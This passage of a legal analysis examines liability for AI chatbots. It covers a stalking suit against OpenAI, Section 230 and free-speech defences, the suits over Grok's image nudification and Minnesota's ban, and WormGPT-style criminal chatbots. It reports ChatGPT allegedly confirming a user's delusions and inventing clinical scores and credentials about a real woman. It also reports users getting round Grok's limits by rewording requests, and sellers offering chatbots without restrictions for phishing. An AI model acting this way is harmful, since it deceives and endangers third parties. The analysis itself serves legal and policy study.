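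The Restatement of product liability defines a product as tangible personal property, but lets courts include other things if people distribute and use them much as they do tangible property. A chatbot is intangible, and it also looks like a service because it runs on the company's servers. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software, but American courts have to work from older cases.

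Tone, who works for the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that product liability shouldn't apply to a chatbot's answers because they, like the contents of a book, are words and ideas. Tone relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that a reference book had identified as safe. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and binding may be. Courts reached similar results in cases about Dungeons & Dragons and violent video games.

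The judges in *Winter* also discussed navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. They suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot fits both what the opinion says about software and what it says about books, since it is software that produces text for people to read.

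Judge Anne Conway faced this problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over the Character.AI companion app. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on the app, killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 Conway let most of her claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a jury or an appeal court, and Conway's ruling doesn't bind a judge in San Francisco.

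Conway's distinction is hard to apply to Doe's case because the reports hurt her through what they said about her. In a suit over the television series *13 Reasons Why*, Netflix defeated a claim about its recommendation algorithm because, as Tone reports, the judge found that there would be no claim without the content. OpenAI could make the same argument.

The comparison with Netflix is imperfect because Netflix's algorithm chose a finished programme, whereas ChatGPT's design determines what it writes. The distinction between design and content works best for features that a court can assess without judging any particular opinion, such as whether the software stores memories of a user, ends a dangerous conversation or makes up professional credentials. Doe therefore has a better design claim over the fake citation style than over the statement that she was manipulative.

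If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, she can still rely on negligence, which also covers carelessly designed services. Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube to encourage addictive use, which substantially contributed to the claimant's mental health problems.

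### Two tests for a bad design

California has used two tests for design defects since 1978, and Doe relies on both. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The test suits obvious failures, such as a car that catches fire while parked. Courts don't use it if jurors would need expert evidence to judge how safe the product should have been.

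Doe argues that nobody expects a helpful assistant to confirm a delusion or denounce a real person. But by 2025 many users knew that chatbots flatter people and make things up, so jurors might disagree about what users expect. A test based on expectations is also awkward to apply to a bystander, who may have none about a product she doesn't use.

The second test weighs risk against utility. The claimant must first show that the design was a cause of her injury. In California the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. Many other states put more of the burden on the claimant and require her to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

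A company's purpose is irrelevant under either test. A table saw maker can be liable for leaving off a cheap guard even though it doesn't want anyone to lose a finger. The risks include foreseeable misuse, so OpenAI couldn't defend the design just by citing its terms, which forbade harassment.

Doe proposes several safer designs. OpenAI could have kept its July 2022 guidelines, which she says required the model to refuse harassment and reject false premises. It could have stopped ChatGPT from describing real, named people, or ended conversations that showed paranoia and a fixation on someone. She points out that OpenAI already used firm refusals to protect copyright. It had also withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, which is evidence that OpenAI could change this behaviour.

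Some of these proposals would make ChatGPT much less useful to honest users. If it refused to describe named people, Doe couldn't use it to write a statement to the police about her stalker. A model also can't reliably reject a false premise when a user describes a private quarrel, because it has only the user's account.

A narrower rule would be easier to defend. ChatGPT could help someone describe a former partner's behaviour but refuse to score the partner numerically or assess them clinically. According to Doe's complaint, OpenAI's usage policies already banned evaluating people on their social behaviour or personal traits, so the company would find it hard to call such a restriction unthinkable. Honest users would lose nothing if the software stopped inventing citation styles. Doe would still have to show that the change would have made a difference. She could more easily show that it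 would have made the reports look less clinical than that it would have changed her stalker's belief that she had wronged him.

### No duty to strangers

American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else. Doe's lawyers respond by citing *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which the California Supreme Court held that ordinary care includes not exposing people to unreasonable danger from a third person's foreseeable conduct. In *Lugtu*, a police officer made a driver stop in the middle of a highway, where a truck hit the car.

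The two positions are compatible. Under a 2021 decision of the same court, a defendant that did nothing to create the danger usually has no duty to protect the victim unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. If the defendant helped create the danger, the ordinary duty of care applies, though judges can still limit it for policy reasons. Doe therefore needs to show that ChatGPT made her situation worse, not just that OpenAI failed to rescue her. The reports help her show this because ChatGPT wrote them, but the voicemails don't because he recorded them himself.

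A special relationship would be harder to establish. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Doe alleges that ChatGPT acted as the man's unlicensed psychologist. But a therapist has professional training and sees patients one at a time, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion users, most of whom its employees will know nothing about.

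OpenAI also cites its lack of knowledge as a defense in other cases. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is strong if the only evidence of the plan was in conversations that nobody at the company read.

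The argument against liability is much weaker once a victim has written to the company. Doe gave OpenAI the man's name and email address, explained how he was using ChatGPT and described the reports. The burden of taking care was then small, because an employee could have opened the account, compared it with the company's rules and looked up the earlier weapons flag. Her case requires only that companies take a reasonable look at a detailed complaint. They would not have to ban everyone whose former partner complains, which would give stalkers a new way to harass people. Tone, who generally opposes liability, accepts that repeated warnings could strengthen the evidence of foreseeability and carelessness, but adds that they would not remove the free-speech objections to recognising a duty.

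Nathan Mubasher, a business and health care lawyer, told the Daily Journal that the decision to restore the account was "significantly harder to defend" than the AI's behaviour, though he considered the claim over the clinical-style reports the most viable of Doe's novel theories. His point about the account is only partly persuasive, because the flag concerned weapons and didn't necessarily reveal a danger to Doe. The man's email a few days later, which linked to a report about her, is better evidence of that danger, and her letter is stronger evidence than either.

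The stronger evidence, however, covers only the period after Doe warned OpenAI. In her letter of 13 November, she wrote that the harassment had already lasted seven months. Her warning can't make OpenAI liable for what he did before she sent it, and only the design claims cover the harassment from the start. If she can prove only negligence after notice, her compensation may be limited to the two months between her letter and his arrest, though that was when he made the worst threats.

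### The stalker's own choices

OpenAI can also argue that the man's crimes were a superseding cause of her injuries. Under the California jury instruction, the company would have to prove that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen this type of conduct. That would be very difficult for harassment after 13 November, since Doe had by then described the earlier harassment in writing. Threats are a common next step in stalking, so they were probably foreseeable too. The bomb threats might not have been, but her claims don't depend on them.

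She may have more trouble with a simpler question, whether he would have done the same things without ChatGPT. He could have opened an account with another chatbot, and many free websites convert text into Base64 in seconds. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, told the Daily Journal that the causation was "very attenuated".

Doe answers that ChatGPT let him produce long, authoritative-looking documents faster and in greater numbers than he could have alone. California law requires her to show only that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in her injury, not the sole cause. She can probably meet that test for the reports ChatGPT wrote after her warning, if the logs contain any. It is harder to show that closing the account would have prevented the threats, and losing access might have made him angrier.

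A November 2026 suit may provide a clearer test. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the claimant alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If that is true, the software's help was much more directly connected to the crime than a psychological report is to a threatening voicemail.

### Section 230 and the fake Grindr profiles

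Section 230 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". *Herrick v. Grindr*, the closest precedent to Doe's case on its facts, shows how strong this protection can be.

Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app for gay men, and told users that Herrick wanted violent sex. More than a thousand men responded, and many went to his home or the restaurant where he worked. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 100 times and received only automatic replies. He sued Grindr over the app's design, arguing that the app should have had tools to detect and block abusive accounts.

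In March 2019 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of Herrick's claims. The judges reasoned that the harm came from what the former boyfriend had posted, and that the missing safety tools were ways of removing those posts. The warning claim also failed because Herrick had closed his own account almost a year before the impersonation began, so a warning to users would not have reached him. The decision was a summary order, which has no force as precedent.

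*Lemmon v. Snap* had the opposite outcome two years later. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed the phone's speed on a photo. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snap would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. In May 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents were suing it as the designer of a dangerous feature. Snap could have removed the filter without checking anything its users posted. The court didn't decide whether the filter was defective.

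The different results in the two cases can be reconciled, because Herrick's injury depended on the false profiles, while nobody's message caused the crash in *Lemmon*. A 2022 case against the video chat site Omegle falls between them. The site had paired an 11-year-old girl with a man who later abused her. A federal judge in Oregon let her design claim continue because Omegle could have kept children and adults apart without monitoring what they said.

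Doe has an argument that Herrick didn't, because ChatGPT wrote the reports, while Herrick's former boyfriend wrote the profiles himself. The statute defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A company whose software invents a 26% integrity score seems at least partly responsible for it. During argument in another case in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the statute's protection, though his remark isn't binding.

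OpenAI could reply that the man supplied the accusations and ChatGPT merely reworked them, much as a word processor formats someone's notes. That argument is stronger for the encoded message, which contained only his words, than for the scores, the invented method and the professional tone, which came from the software. Section 230 may well protect OpenAI for the encoded message. The same question of who supplied the content could arise over images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

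The claim about the account is weaker. Courts often treat decisions to remove or keep a user as part of publishing, and complaints don't usually change that, as Herrick's hundred complaints show. Doe should therefore argue that OpenAI kept writing harmful text for a man she had warned it about, not just that it failed to ban him.

A company's own statements can fall outside Section 230 as well. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles with nude photographs of her, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them taken down. Yahoo did nothing for about two months. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim but not a claim over the broken promise. Doe alleges that OpenAI promised "appropriate action", but her complaint includes no separate claim for breaking that promise. To bring one, she would probably have to show that the assurance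 was definite enough and that she relied on it, for instance by not going elsewhere for help.

State attorneys general have used a similar approach on a larger scale. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Because OpenAI made these claims itself, the states don't need to establish who is legally responsible for ChatGPT's answers or whether ChatGPT is a product.

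### The First Amendment

Awarding damages for speech can violate the First Amendment even in a private lawsuit. Tone warns that developers can't review every answer in advance, so broad liability would lead them to block whole subjects, including everyday advice on cleaning products and leaking roofs. He proposes comparing a chatbot with a book or a stranger. People can accept or reject what they read or hear, and courts have generally refused to hold publishers and strangers responsible when someone follows bad advice.

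In *Garcia*, Conway held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. She questioned whether strings of words chosen by a language model express anything. That is a weak basis for denying protection, because readers can learn from a text no matter what produced it, and the First Amendment also protects readers.

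Doe has a better answer to Tone's argument, which depends on people being free to judge advice for themselves. She never asked ChatGPT for advice. Her stalker sent its reports to people she knew, and her own scepticism couldn't protect her from what they might believe. The First Amendment has never fully protected threats or false statements that damage a private person's reputation. Tone himself accepts that knowingly coaching a bank robber through the robbery is different from explaining in general terms how robberies work.

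Strict liability for words is still hard to justify. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, even when the plaintiff is a private person. Judges disagree about whether this rule covers purely private matters such as a breakup. But if Doe could recover for damage to her reputation just by calling the software defective, she would bypass a safeguard that protects newspapers. Her negligence claim doesn't have this problem, because it requires fault. It also affects less speech, since a duty to act on a detailed complaint would not restrict other users' conversations.

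The Florida court may rule on some of these points first. The widow in the university shooting case has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Other claims over violence are in California courts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports on two suits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, whom he killed before killing himself. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit over his death while a state court considers the suit over hers. That ruling was procedural, but the state case could help establish what duty a chatbot company owes to someone who never used its product.

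### Why the scam victim may have no claim

The woman who sent her savings to an invented engineer could use many of Doe's arguments. The persona app wrote the messages, romance fraud was foreseeable, and a character that admitted to being software would have been a safer design. But she lost only money, so the economic loss rule and the similar limit in negligence law are obstacles to her claims.

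There are two main reasons for the rule. First, when a product fails to work, the buyer's remedy should come from the contract, because buyer and seller could have agreed on a price that reflected the risk. Second, financial losses spread much further than physical ones. In 2015 a huge gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of people out of their homes, and local shops lost their customers. The California Supreme Court decided in 2019 that the shops could not sue the gas company in negligence for lost income alone, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit who could recover.

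Neither reason fits the scam very well. The woman had no contract with the app's owner and couldn't have negotiated over the risk. The swindler also used the app to take money from her in particular, so her loss wasn't an indirect result of someone else's accident. A judge could reasonably make an exception for her, but it would affect many other industries. Fraudsters also use banks, phones and email, and the companies that provide these services could each face claims from many victims.

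She might try to avoid the rule by claiming for the distress the fraud caused her. If she became seriously ill, she could argue that her loss was no longer purely financial, but a court might still compensate her for the illness and not for her lost savings. Doe is better placed because her main injuries are fear and humiliation, although she too must satisfy the limits on claims for emotional distress without physical injury.

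California's unfair competition law, the basis of Doe's last claim, wouldn't let the woman recover from the company the savings she sent to the swindler. A court can order a company to change its practices or return money it took from the claimant, but not to pay damages. The company received only the swindler's subscription fee.

The economic loss rule generally doesn't protect a company that commits fraud itself, so she could still recover if she proved that the company lied to her and intended her to rely on the lie. She would also have a claim if she proved that it knowingly helped the swindler. Either way, she would have to prove what the company knew or intended, which the design claim would not have required.

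## Grok and the laws against nudification tools

Nudification software alters a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear undressed. Specialist apps already did this, and some advertised on social media with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want". In late December 2025, users found that Grok, a general chatbot, would do much the same and post the result in public. People in the pictures have sued its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, mostly with the kinds of claims that Doe brought against OpenAI. Minnesota's legislature instead banned the function itself.

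### What users did with Grok

xAI had built Grok into Musk's social network, X, where anyone could reply to a photograph and ask the chatbot to alter it. On 31 December Musk asked Grok to put him in a bikini, and the practice took off. Other users made the same request about women and children who had not agreed to it. Grok was not supposed to produce complete nudity on X, but users got round the limit by rewording their requests.

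The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It took a random sample of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and estimated that 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times also published an estimate in the millions. The group counted sexualised images rather than victims, so its figure can't be used to work out how many showed a real person who had been clothed in the original photograph.

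On 8 January xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. A popular pro-Musk account had said that criticising Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. Musk replied that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The pen comparison has the same weakness as Ferguson's pencil comparison in the Rytr case, because Grok itself draws the body from the sentence the user types.

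### The suits against xAI

A South Carolina woman filed a class action in a federal court in California on 23 January 2026. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She alleges that X refused to remove the image and that more than 100 people saw it over three days. Her suit makes eleven claims, including product liability, negligence, public nuisance, invasion of privacy, defamation and unfair business practices.

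Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York the same month over sexualised images of her. Her lawyers call Grok an unsafe product and a public nuisance. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case there, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports. xAI is using its terms against someone who says its software harmed her, unlike WhatsApp, which used its terms against a company that had attacked WhatsApp users. The tactic should work less well against a victim who never opened an account and so never accepted any terms.

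Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California on 16 March. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos, Sugar and colleagues, 2026) alleges that someone the first girl knew turned school and family photographs into sexually explicit images and a video, and shared them online. He allegedly made them with another company's app, which had licensed Grok. The lawyers believe that xAI's own servers produced the files and sent them back through the app, but they have not yet proved it. If they are right, xAI was running the model at the time and can't easily put all the blame on the app.

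The teenagers make thirteen claims. Three rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual abuse material claim $150,000 without proving the exact size of their loss. The others include profiting from sex trafficking, using the girls' likenesses commercially, defective design, negligence, infliction of emotional distress and public nuisance.

The claims under Masha's Law require xAI to have acted knowingly, but probably nobody there saw these files before the app's customer did. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that xAI knew what would happen, because an image model that can produce sexual images of adults can't be prevented from producing them of children. Even if that is true, it shows only the kind of general knowledge that wasn't enough in *Taamneh*. The design and negligence claims avoid this problem.

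### "Spicy" marketing and missing safeguards

xAI promoted Grok's permissiveness from the start. It announced the first version in 2023 as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected, and in 2025 it offered a "Spicy Mode" for images and videos. Grok's account posted instructions for using the mode to make explicit content. In August 2025 Musk defended the feature by referring to the contest between VHS and Betamax, apparently because pornography was easier to find on VHS.

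This marketing shows that xAI wanted customers for sexual images. It is weaker evidence that xAI wanted customers to undress real people, because plenty of adults want sexual images of invented people. Fleming's "catch a cheater" banners described the misuse itself. xAI's conduct after the trend began is more damaging. On 1 January, an xAI engineer answered a user's complaint about altered photographs of children, so at least one employee knew of the problem. Musk joked about the trend the next day, and a week later xAI kept the function for paying users. Requiring payment may make abusers easier to trace, but xAI also earns money from them.

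The teenagers' lawyers list the safeguards that other developers use: removing sexual material from the training data, hiring outsiders to try to defeat the model's protections, rejecting certain requests and checking each finished image before the user sees it. They allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard methods. xAI did instruct Grok not to create child sexual abuse material, but it also told Grok, in its published instructions, to "assume good intent" and not to treat the word "girl" as a sign that someone was underage.

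Under *Grokster*, missing filters would be weak evidence of inducement, but they are central to a design defect claim because competitors' filters suggest that a safer design was feasible. xAI can reply that it now acts against abuse. In a July 2026 suit against one of its own users, it said it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. Plaintiffs could cite the same figures to show that xAI can recognise the images.

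xAI's argument under Section 230 looks weaker than OpenAI's in Doe's case. ChatGPT partly reworked accusations that the stalker had supplied. A user who uploads a school photograph supplies nothing unlawful, and the teenagers' lawyers stress that the picture became unlawful only when xAI's servers altered it.

No court appears to have ruled on a motion to dismiss any of these three suits. The rulings so far are procedural. In the women's class action, a judge let the claimants keep their names secret (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*) and declined to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

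But the number of claims is growing. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), two Arkansas families and a British member of parliament have also sued. In the same filing, the office also states that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other possible legal losses.

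### Minnesota's ban on a function

In a lawsuit over a defective design, a jury decides after the harm whether the product should have been safer. A legislature can instead prohibit a specific software function. Minnesota did this with a law that the governor signed on 7 May 2026, after legislators voted 197 to 1 for it. In February, three women had testified at a hearing that a man they trusted had used ordinary photographs to make sexual images of them and dozens of others.

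The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines nudifying by its result. The altered image must show an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person didn't show, and it must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person. Intimate parts include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so the definition can cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made.

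The law prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user nudify an image with it, or from doing so on the user's behalf. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. It exempts tools that require the user's technical skill, meaning a substantial use of human skill and judgment to shape the result. The exemption is meant to protect conventional editing programs such as Photoshop.

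The text of Minnesota's law doesn't require intent or knowledge, and it has no exception for consent. A company can therefore break it even if its terms forbid nudification, or if a woman uses the software on a photograph of herself. Taking reasonable precautions is no defence, though a court might read some element of knowledge into the word "allow". One unlawful function is enough to break the law, however many lawful functions the software has, whereas the federal ban on stalkerware covers only devices "primarily useful" for secret interception and requires that the seller at least have reason to know this.

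The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a thousand successful requests could in theory cost a company $500 million. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The law leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a company can still raise it as a defence.

xAI clearly controls Grok. A developer that publishes open weights is harder to classify, because it lets people download the model but no longer controls their copies. It might rely on the exemption if the model is difficult to use. However, the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, and someone who struggles to install a program may then need only one sentence to undress a classmate.

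### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on 31 July and again on 4 September. He reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm wouldn't have waited almost three months to sue, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", in a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*.

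xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The ban had been in force for two months. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it says little about which side will win. The federal government supports xAI. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the Justice Department filed in its favour in August.

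xAI accepts that Minnesota may act against fake nude images that people spread without consent. But it objects that this law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much of it. Its examples are shirtless men, people in swimwear and a picture of two heavily built politicians as sumo wrestlers. It also objects that the law has no exception for consent, art, medicine or news, and punishes companies that try to prevent misuse. It argues that existing laws against spreading such images are enough. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which shows little sympathy for Musk or nudification apps, agrees that the law is not narrowly tailored.

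The state answers that it regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. It notes that xAI calls Grok's image generator a tool and says that users create the pictures, and argues that any right to free speech therefore belongs to the users. The state compares the function to lock picks, whose sale isn't speech even if a buyer uses them to break into a bookshop. It adds that people can still make the same image in Photoshop, and that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The state also argues that laws against spreading the images come too late, because the person is harmed as soon as the software makes the picture, and more than half of victims don't know who did it.

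The state gives persuasive reasons for acting against suppliers, and much of what the law covers, such as sexual images of real children, has no constitutional protection. The state's claim that it is regulating only a function is less convincing. A lock pick works the same way whatever books are behind the door, but nobody can tell whether Grok has performed the forbidden function without looking at what the picture shows.

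The state's treatment of satire is also inconsistent. It claims that the realism test "fully exempts parody", but under that test only the body part has to look real, not the scene. A viewer may know that a governor never wrestled in a sumo ring and still believe that the bare chest is his. Elsewhere the state says that a picture of a shirtless politician is acceptable if someone makes it without automatic tools, which suggests that Grok would not be allowed to make it.

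The state also quotes *Grokster* on the impossibility of suing every individual wrongdoer. That is a reason a legislature might want to hold the supplier liable, but the Supreme Court then required proof that the supplier had encouraged the wrong, a requirement Minnesota has dropped. A narrower law could keep most of the benefit while excluding images of adults in ordinary swimwear, adding an exception for consent and protecting companies that have effective safeguards. The swimwear exclusion, however, would also leave out many of the pictures that started the dispute.

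### The European and British bans

The EU added its own ban to the AI Act through an amendment that came into force in July 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It covers AI used to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Consent is a sensible legal test, but it is hard for software to apply because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. A cautious company may have to disable the function for everyone, which is what Minnesota requires.

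Britain first legislated against users. Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without the person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 covered tools, in wording close to the Fraud Act's. It criminalised making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a program "made or adapted" for creating sexual abuse images of children. In December 2025 the government said it would outlaw nudification tools as well.

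The British wording depends on what someone built or altered the tool to do. It covers a specialist app or a model fine-tuned on abusive pictures, but it might not cover a general image editor that can also undress people. Minnesota's wording covers the general editor because it depends only on what a user can get the software to do, but it also covers companies that tried to prevent the misuse and failed.

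### Could a law ban deceptive conversation?

No similar law could simply ban software that writes as an invented person. An inspector can test a nudification tool by uploading a photograph and comparing it with the output, which is normally enough to show what the software has done. But an inspector could not tell from love letters written as a widowed engineer whether the software was being used for fraud, because the same letters could be used in a novel, a role-playing game or a course that teaches bank staff to recognise romance fraud.

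Minnesota's realism test wouldn't help with conversational software, because legitimate text may need to be realistic too. A cartoonist can often make a point with a drawing that nobody mistakes for a photograph, but a novelist needs believable dialogue, and a course on fraud needs convincing sample letters. The exemption for technical skill also transfers badly, because it would favour experienced fraudsters over beginners who want help with a short story.

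The argument about the moment of harm is also weaker for love letters. An undressed image arguably violates someone's dignity even if only the requester sees it, while an unsent love letter, like Rytr's unpublished reviews, hurts nobody. A legislature would therefore find it harder to explain why it must ban the tool instead of punishing the sender.

The First Amendment would also be a greater obstacle. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, because a statement doesn't lose its protection just by being false. States may punish fraud, but fraud requires more than a false statement. Even laws aimed at users have had mixed results. Fortune (2026) notes that a court blocked California's law on election deepfakes, while Minnesota's had so far survived. Minnesota's law, part of the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, punishes people who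 use deepfakes to influence elections but doesn't regulate the software.

Narrower bans could work if they named functions that an inspector can observe. A law could forbid services from sending messages to strangers in a human character's name without telling them that software wrote the messages. To check, an inspector would open an account, have the service contact a test profile and read the messages it sent. The ban wouldn't affect novelists, because their characters don't message strangers. But it also wouldn't have covered the app used in the dating-site scam, because the man copied its messages by hand.

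Another candidate for a ban is the kind of report that Doe's stalker sent to her family. Software that gives a named private person an invented clinical score does something fairly close to nudification, because it attaches a realistic but false detail to a real, identifiable person without their consent, and much of this is visible in the output. A ban would need exceptions for psychologists, courts and perhaps biographers, and a judge would have to decide when an opinion about a former partner becomes a clinical assessment. It would still be much easier to apply than a general ban on deceptive conversation.

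## Modified models: how the law divides liability between developer and fine-tuner

It is hard to say who "controls" a tool when one company trains the model, a second modifies it and a third sells the result. Criminals already sell chatbots built this way. To hold anyone other than the seller responsible, a court would have to decide how much of the finished product is attributable to the company that trained the original model.

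### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT went on sale in the summer of 2023 on HackForums, where Huddleston had advertised NanoCore. Its seller offered it as a chatbot without the usual restrictions, and it ran on GPT-J, a model whose weights the research group EleutherAI had published for anyone to use. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) gives prices of €60 to €100 a month, or €550 a year, and reports that one of its creators soon shut it down. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) names the developer as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer.

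Other sellers kept using the name "WormGPT", which, according to CyberScoop, now describes a class of products usually built from open-source models. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two it had found on BreachForums, a criminal marketplace. One, advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. The other, advertised in February 2025, ran on xAI's Grok, and customers used it through the messaging app Telegram. Both were meant to help criminals write malicious code and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords.

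In The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, Cato researcher Vitaly Simonovich says the sellers had put their own layer on top of Grok and Mixtral and had not exploited a flaw in either model. The seller using Grok may therefore have been a deployer with a bad purpose, not a fine-tuner, and if the requests went to xAI's servers, xAI could have cut the seller off. Mistral had published Mixtral's weights, so the other seller could have run a copy without Mistral's knowledge. Neither company answered The Record's questions.

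No prosecution of Morais or the two later sellers appears to have become public. A British prosecutor could probably bring Fraud Act charges against someone who advertised such a product. The developers of the original models are in a very different position, because nothing suggests that EleutherAI, Mistral or xAI encouraged the sellers or knew about them in time to act. A victim suing one of these developers would probably have to argue that its model was a defective product.

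### Who counts as the manufacturer in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault and defines software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Under this directive, Jane Doe wouldn't have difficulty showing that ChatGPT is a product. The European Parliament explains that the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

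The directive does not, however, treat information as a product, and its preamble gives e-books and mere source code as examples. A developer that publishes only weights could make the seemingly weak argument that a file of numbers is also information, but the preamble lists AI systems among its examples of software. A court might well call a model file a component, because it does nothing until another program runs it, and the directive covers intangible components too.

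A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it or sells it under their own name. In the dating-site scam, the fine-tuner and the app's owner would probably both qualify. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the company that built it into the finished product, and a victim can claim the full amount from either. But the component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the finished product's design. That defence would help the base developer if the complaint is that the app's characters never admit to being software.

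The directive has a separate rule for altered products. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer of it. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee that change; and
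- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

The modifier can still escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that the modification did not affect.

The condition about risk assessments can leave a careful base developer worse off than a careless one. If the developer writes in its assessment that people will turn its model into romantic companions, a fine-tuner's doing so isn't a substantial change, because the developer foresaw it. The developer then loses a useful argument that the fine-tuner's product is separate from its own. A careless developer that foresaw nothing could make that argument more easily. Either way, the fine-tuner will usually be a manufacturer, since it developed a product and sold it under its own name.

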